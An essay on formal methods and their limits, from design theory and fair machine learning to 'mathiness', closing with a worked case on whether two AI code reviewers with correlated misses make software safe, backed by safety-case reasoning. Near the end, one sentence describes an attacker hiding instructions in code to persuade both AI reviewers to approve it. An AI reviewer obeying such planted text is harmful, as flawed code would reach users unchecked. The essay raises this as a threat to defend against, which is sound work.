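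Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different account in "The Structure of Ill Structured Problems", published the same year. He saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem. An architect may begin designing a house with only vague requirements, but then divides the work into smaller problems, such as the floor plan and the heating, and recalls further requirements along the way. At any moment, the architect is working on a fairly well-defined problem. Simon's account fits designing a house better than reducing poverty, because a client can say when a house is acceptable, while people disagree about what would count as success against poverty. In such cases, a formal analysis can still work out what follows from each formulation of the problem, but choosing between formulations requires some other basis.

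The architect Christopher Alexander turned against formal methods after inventing one. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), he listed 141 requirements for a village in India and recorded which ones affected each other. He then used a mathematical procedure to divide the requirements into groups with as few links between groups as possible, so that a designer could deal with each group separately.

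A year later, in "A City Is Not a Tree", Alexander argued that this kind of division doesn't fit living cities. In a tree, two groups can't overlap unless one contains the other. But on a street corner in Berkeley, people waiting at the traffic light read the newspapers on display outside a drugstore. The light and the newspaper rack work together, yet a planner who uses a tree would put one with the roads and the other with the shop. With 20 elements, a tree allows at most 19 groups of two or more. If groups can overlap, there can be more than a million. By 1971 Alexander had rejected the study of design methods, at least when people separated it from the practice of design.

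Alexander's argument about cities is itself mathematical, and it is an objection to tree structures, not to mathematics. Engineers can use a table called a design structure matrix to record which parts of a product affect each other without forcing the parts into a tree. In the survey of 106 engineers, 12% had used one at work. But using a better structure doesn't address Alexander's later complaint that many people who studied design methods no longer designed anything, and so never found out whether the methods helped.

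Donald Schön criticized professional education more broadly in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He used the term "technical rationality" for the view that professionals solve problems by applying scientific theory. He objected that a professional first has to decide what the problem is, and can't do so just by applying theory. In one of his cases, an architecture student can't fit a school building to a sloping site. Her teacher sketches a different layout, looks at how it affects the slope, and keeps adjusting both the layout and his idea of what the building needs.

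Schön's cases are good evidence that skilled people do more than apply theory, but they don't show how often professional judgment is right. Psychologists have measured this for predictions such as diagnoses and students' grades. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas and other mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. These results weaken the case for relying on judgment once a problem has been set, but they don't contradict Schön's point about setting the problem, because someone had already decided what to predict in these studies.

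### Formal vocabulary in AI

Philip Agre, who trained as an AI researcher at MIT, criticised the field's vocabulary in *Computation and Human Experience* and the essay "Toward a Critical Technical Practice", both from 1997. He argued that AI researchers used technical terms with two meanings, one precise and one vague. "Planning", for example, ordinarily covers almost anything people do to prepare for action, but in the AI of the 1970s and 1980s it meant constructing a sequence of steps from a starting state to a goal and then carrying them out. Researchers could write a program that did this and present it as a theory of how people act. When such programs failed in changing surroundings, the researchers concluded that the programs needed better planning, and rarely considered that much everyday activity might involve little planning of this kind. In the 1980s, Agre and David Chapman had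 written Pengi, a program that played a video game by reacting to its immediate surroundings instead of making plans.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon had already answered this line of work in 1993. They argued that Pengi used symbols, such as an internal marker for the bee chasing the player, so it fit the existing theory of intelligence as symbol processing. But if every internal state that tracks something in the world counts as a symbol, the theory rules out very little. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility also rules out very little if whole histories can count as outcomes.

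A better reply to Agre is that precise definitions can also help researchers find failures. In 1987 Chapman used a formal definition of planning to prove that no program can solve every planning problem when the effects of actions depend on the situation. He could not have proved this about planning in the ordinary sense. The vocabulary causes problems when researchers prove or build something in a word's precise sense and then report it in the ordinary sense.

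Andrew Selbst and colleagues described a similar mistake in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (2019). Researchers in fair machine learning try to keep programs from treating groups of people unjustly, and they usually define fairness by a formula. They fall into what the paper calls the "formalism trap" when they forget that no formula can capture the full meaning of fairness, which depends on procedure and context and is open to dispute.

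| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but would not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, 80% of flags are correct and the program finds 80% of the people who would reoffend, so it is fair by those two measures. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2, so it is unfair by a third. A short calculation shows that no program can equalise all three measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or every flag is correct. Selbst and colleagues argue that we can't use mathematics to decide which measure should count. A developer who picks one formula and announces that the program is fair is therefore presenting their own choice as a mathematical result.

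Rediet Abebe and colleagues gave a partial reply in "Roles for Computing in Social Change" (2020), arguing that formal work can help because it forces people to state their choices explicitly, so others can contest them. Mathematics can also show that a technical solution doesn't exist. In a 2016 argument about COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts, critics pointed to unequal error rates while the company that sold it pointed to equally accurate scores. Theorems published soon afterwards showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, no score short of perfect prediction could satisfy both sides. The theorems clarified what the two sides disagreed about without settling which was right.

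### Mathiness

The economist Paul Romer introduced the word "mathiness" in a 2015 article about theories of economic growth. He argued that good mathematical theory connects words tightly to symbols, and symbols to things people can measure. In mathiness these connections are loose, so a reader may accept a claim about the world because of algebra that doesn't support it.

One of his examples depends on the order of two limits. Suppose an economy's growth always reaches 2% a year eventually, but takes longer when new ideas are rarer. Average growth is 2% if we first let the period of observation become infinitely long and then make ideas ever rarer, but zero if we take the limits in the opposite order. Real data cover a finite period, so a theorist who reports only the first calculation has shown little about what the data should look like.

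Romer's targets were mostly economists on the other side of a dispute about competition and growth, and a defender of formalism could say he was simply describing bad modelling. But he also worried that if readers can't easily distinguish careful theory from mathiness, they will stop making the effort to read either.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt applied the term to AI research in "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018). One of their examples is the paper that introduced the optimiser Adam. Its experiments showed that Adam trained neural networks well, but it also contained a theorem about convex problems, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. The proof was also wrong. In 2018, Sashank Reddi and colleagues gave a convex counterexample in which the loss for a number x between −1 and 1 is 3x on every third step and −x on the other two. The losses add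 up to x over three steps, so the best choice is −1. But Adam scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so with some settings the one large gradient moves x towards −1 by less than the two small gradients move it towards 1, and x ends up at 1, the worst possible value. Developers kept using Adam and its variants because their confidence came from the experiments.

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised authors who cite theorems too broadly, such as those who use the no-free-lunch theorem to excuse methods without guarantees. Their examples included one of Steinhardt's own papers, which discussed a mathematical concept that had little to do with the algorithm it proposed.

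Evidence of mathiness since then consists mostly of individual cases. Two examples are the proof that human-like AI is intractable and the limit on language models derived from the time hierarchy theorem. Both start from sound results, but their conclusions about real systems don't follow from those results. Diaz-Rodriguez's complaint that theorems about deep learning rarely lead to observable predictions suggests a wider problem, but it doesn't measure how common mathiness is.

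Some experimental evidence suggests that irrelevant mathematics impresses people. In 2012 Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate research abstracts, some with an added sentence containing a meaningless equation. The equation raised ratings from people in the humanities and social sciences, but not from those in mathematics, science and technology. If this holds for AI papers, a spurious theorem may mislead policymakers and journalists more than it misleads AI researchers.

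A paper can rely on a false premise without being mathy. Schaipp and colleagues also applied a convex theorem to networks that aren't convex, but they acknowledged the mismatch and tested the theorem's predictions on language models. A proof assistant could have caught the error in the Adam paper's proof, but not the gap between convex problems and neural networks.

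## What checks does the application of a theory need?

Schaipp and colleagues could use a theorem with a false premise because they tested its predictions on real language models. Most applications of a theory need several checks like this, which a small example can illustrate.

Suppose a company has two AI systems review every change to its software, and each misses 1 error in 100. If the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 of the errors, or 1 in 10,000. If the second reviewer instead misses half of the errors that the first one misses, both miss 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but 50 times as many errors get through in the second.

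The numbers are only illustrative, since present AI reviewers miss far more than 1 error in 100, but *The End of Code Review* (2026) does propose this kind of check. It argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, and its main safeguard against missed defects is to require several independent agents to agree before a change is merged. It concedes that an agent may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code if both come from the same family.

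### State the exact claim

Nobody can test the claim that two reviewers make software safe. The company could instead claim that, over the next year, at most 1 in 10,000 of the security flaws its programmers introduce will get past both reviewers. This version specifies the kind of error, the code, the period and the number. It doesn't cover other failures, such as a programmer ignoring a correct warning so that the flaw still reaches users.

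### Tie each term to a measurement

"Miss" needs a definition precise enough that two people would count the same misses. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into programs such as Firefox. A model got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst found 32.5%. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. If the company counted any comment on the right file as a detection, the average miss rate in this test would fall from 37% to about 12%.

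The company could also measure the wrong thing. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but that the reviewer found only 8.1% of the known defects.

Any measured miss rate also depends on a list of known errors. Errors that nobody has found are not on the list and are probably harder to spot, so the true miss rate is probably higher.

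### List the premises and test them

The figure of 1 in 10,000 assumes that the measured miss rates hold for this company's code, that both reviewers read every change, and that their misses are independent. The company can check its records to see whether both reviewers read every change. It can check the miss rates by running the reviewers on past errors in its own code. This second check is worth doing because AI reviewers did worse on large industrial code collections, according to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026).

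People often assume independence without testing it. The best-known test comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Engineers hoped that the teams' mistakes would be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

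Of the 27 versions, six never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Version 3 failed 2,297 times and version 20 failed 936 times, so independent failures would have coincided about twice, but the two versions failed together 325 times. Version 12 failed in all 71 cases where version 7 failed.

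Four of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them. Other teams' experiments also found more joint failures than we would expect if the versions failed independently.

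*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 48 versions that passed the entry test produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, so redundancy can help even when failures are not independent. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad version, which accounted for more than half of all failures.

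AI reviewers don't seem to be independent either. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best model missed 58 flaws, and the seven other models all missed the same 23 of these. Any partner the company chose for the best model would therefore have missed at least 23 of those 58 flaws, or about 40%, although the strongest partners missed only about a quarter of flaws overall. If all eight models had missed flaws independently at the average rate, the expected number of flaws missed by all of them would have been about 0.1.

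*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies. These figures suggest that different models make mistakes for similar reasons, but they don't show how often both models are wrong, which the company needs to know.

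Buying the two reviewers from different companies may therefore not help much. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model family did not simply explain the errors that AI judges share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found no clear effect of family among 15 small models that answered estimation questions.

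The errors of a person and an AI system may overlap less. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Claude Opus 5 missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those that people found only after the code was merged. The two rates would be equal if the model's misses were independent of the reviewers' misses. Still, the model found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

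### Find the premise that matters most

The company can change one premise at a time and see how much the conclusion changes. If each reviewer misses 2 errors in 100 instead of 1 and they remain independent, the joint miss rate rises from 1 to 4 in 10,000. Overlap in the errors they miss can make a much larger difference.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors that both miss |
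|---|---|
| 1% (independence) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they have nothing in common. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the input is hard and that another program may fail on it too. Suppose 2% of errors are hard, each reviewer misses half of the hard ones independently at random, and neither misses any easy ones. Each reviewer then misses 1% of all errors, but both miss the same quarter of the hard ones, which is 0.5% of all errors.

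Programs written by AI show some evidence of this effect. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, than on ordinary cases. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

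### Make a prediction that could fail

The company could test the reviewers on 1,000 errors that programmers discovered after the reviewers' training ended, since a model may remember an older error and its fix. Before the test, the company would write down how many of these errors it expects both reviewers to miss. The expected number is 0.1 if the reviewers miss errors independently and 5 if their overlap is one half. If both reviewers miss the same four errors, the company can confidently reject independence.

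As in held-out tests of scaling laws, nobody should have used these errors to choose or adjust the reviewers. If the company tried ten pairs of reviewers on the same errors and kept the pair with the fewest joint misses, that low number would partly reflect luck.

If no error gets past both reviewers, the company can reject an overlap of one half, because such a clean result would then have a probability of only 0.7%. But it can't conclude that the reviewers are independent, just as a privacy audit can refute a claim but not confirm it. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of no joint misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

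p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean test on n errors therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the joint miss rate. With 1,000 errors, the bound is 1 in 333.

To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test the two reviewers on 30,000 errors and find no joint misses. A pair whose true rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time, and a pair with a tenth of that rate would pass 74% of the time. The errors also have to resemble those that the reviewers will meet in use, and they have to be separate trials, so a hundred copies of one mistake don't count as a hundred errors.

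Testing two reviewers separately requires fewer errors than testing them together, but it relies on an assumption of independence. If each reviewer finds all of 300 errors, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000 for the chance that both miss the same error, which assumes that one reviewer's misses are independent of the other's. Testing the pair directly to reach the same bound would take 30,000 errors, so the assumption replaces the other 29,700.

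Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), make the same objection to N-version programming in aircraft. Suppose a flight-control system must have a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy continuously would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. They could instead estimate each version's failure rate and multiply the rates, but only if they knew that the versions failed independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. The true rate might be a thousand times higher, once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing one pair would still probably not produce a joint failure.

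Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand hours without failure is therefore little evidence about the next million. Other evidence, such as a developer's record, adds less than people might hope. By a similar calculation, if a development method has worked on all eight projects that used it, the chance that it will work on the ninth is 90%.

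### Compare with a forecast that needs no theory

A theory can predict fairly well and still be less useful than a simple rule. For the two reviewers, one rule that needs no theory is to assume that the pair will miss as many errors as its better member, or 1 in 100. If the pair actually misses 1 in 200, this forecast is wrong by a factor of 2, and the forecast that assumes independence is wrong by a factor of 50.

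*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the data for such a comparison. Nine language models answered questions such as whether one sentence followed from another, and the panel's answer was the one most of them gave. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and ran three tests of 1,000 items each.

| Test | Panel's accuracy | Accuracy predicted by independence | Accuracy of the best single judge |
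|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | about 94% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | about 92% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | about 96% | 91.2% |

In all three tests, the simple rule of using the best judge's accuracy as the forecast predicted the panel's accuracy better than the theory did. The comparison slightly favors the simple rule because it picks the best judge after the results are known, although the theory's forecast also used error rates from the same items.

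Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using the formula

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. If the independence forecast fails, a correction like this one may still make the theory useful, but the corrected forecast needs its own test.

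### Keep watching after deployment

The reviewers, the code and the people who write it will all change. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the share of bugs that the AI reviewer caught rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5. An upgrade can also increase the overlap between the errors that two reviewers miss. Suppose new versions halve each reviewer's misses, from 1 in 100 errors to 1 in 200, but raise the shared portion of those misses from 20% to 60%. The errors that get past both reviewers then rise from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Two suppliers might also switch to the same underlying model without telling the company.

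The company can insert known errors into a sample of changes each month, count how many get past both reviewers, and remove them all before release. If it inserts 1,000 errors a month and the reviewers' misses are independent, both reviewers should miss the same error about once every ten months. Two such misses in one month would be a good reason to withdraw the claim. Inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the company should also trace every flaw that turns up later to the review that missed it.

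### How a safety case separates the doubts

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) distinguishes doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises ("logic doubt") from doubt about whether we know enough about the system and its surroundings ("epistemic doubt"). It mentions a formally correct proof that God exists, a conclusion that will lead most readers to examine the proof's premises.

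For large safety cases, Rushby suggests having software check the logic so that people can concentrate on the premises. An evaluator could also remove one assumption and see how the conclusion changes. Without assuming independence, the company can prove only that at most 1 error in 100 gets past both reviewers, because any error that both miss is also missed by each one. The improvement from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 therefore depends entirely on independence, and the evaluator can ask for evidence of it.

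Rushby expects it to be especially hard to show that a safety case is complete, for example that developers have thought of every hazard. An attacker might hide instructions in code to persuade both reviewers to approve it. A test on ordinary programming errors would not reveal this danger, however many errors it included.

A safety case can also create false confidence. After a fire destroyed a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their authors already believed, and they worry that AI developers could produce them too. They object that most AI safety cases rely on tests of a finished system, whereas aerospace engineers also show how their design decisions made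 an accident less likely. The company could do something similar by replacing one AI reviewer with a tool that runs the code, so that the tool and the remaining reviewer look for errors in different ways, but it would still have to measure how much the errors they miss overlap.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends safety cases that developers can maintain and adapt, because fine-tuning, added tools and new uses can change an AI system's risks. In the company's case, the logic would stay the same, but each new version of a reviewer would raise the doubt about independence again.

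### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Knight and Leveson advised engineers to defer using N-version programming in systems where a failure could endanger lives "until further evidence is available". They stressed that their results came from one application and did not show that the method never works. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue for an obligation to demonstrate that software meets any numerical safety requirements set for it. Frey and his colleagues, by contrast, placed the burden of proof mainly on critics of a widely used method.

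How much evidence a premise needs depends on how much harm would result if it were false. Suppose the company's programmers introduce 10,000 flaws a year, and replacing human reviewers with the AI pair would save $500,000. Both AI reviewers would miss 1 flaw a year under independence and 50 with an overlap of one half. Suppose also that the human reviewers would have caught these flaws. If each missed flaw costs $1,000, the change saves money in either case, so the company hardly needs to know about the overlap. If each costs $100,000, the losses are $100,000 under independence and $5 million with the overlap, so the decision depends on the independence premise.

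In the expensive case, the change pays for itself only if fewer than 5 flaws a year, or 1 in 2,000, get past both reviewers. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take a test on 6,000 flaws in which at least one reviewer catches each flaw. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 flaws, so working out which rate the decision requires can save a lot of testing.

People who want to make the change should provide this evidence, since they are asking others to accept the risk and usually have the best access to the reviewers. Frey's argument works better for methods with a long record and for mistakes that people notice quickly. AI reviewers have a short record, and a security flaw that gets past review can stay hidden for years. Human review should have to meet the same standard, because people also miss bugs.

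Some requirements are too strict to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that developers of life-critical software must either accept a lower requirement or stop relying on experiments to show that they have met it, and they found neither option appealing. The company has an easier option. It can keep human reviewers for code that could injure someone and use the AI pair alone only where a missed error would do little harm.
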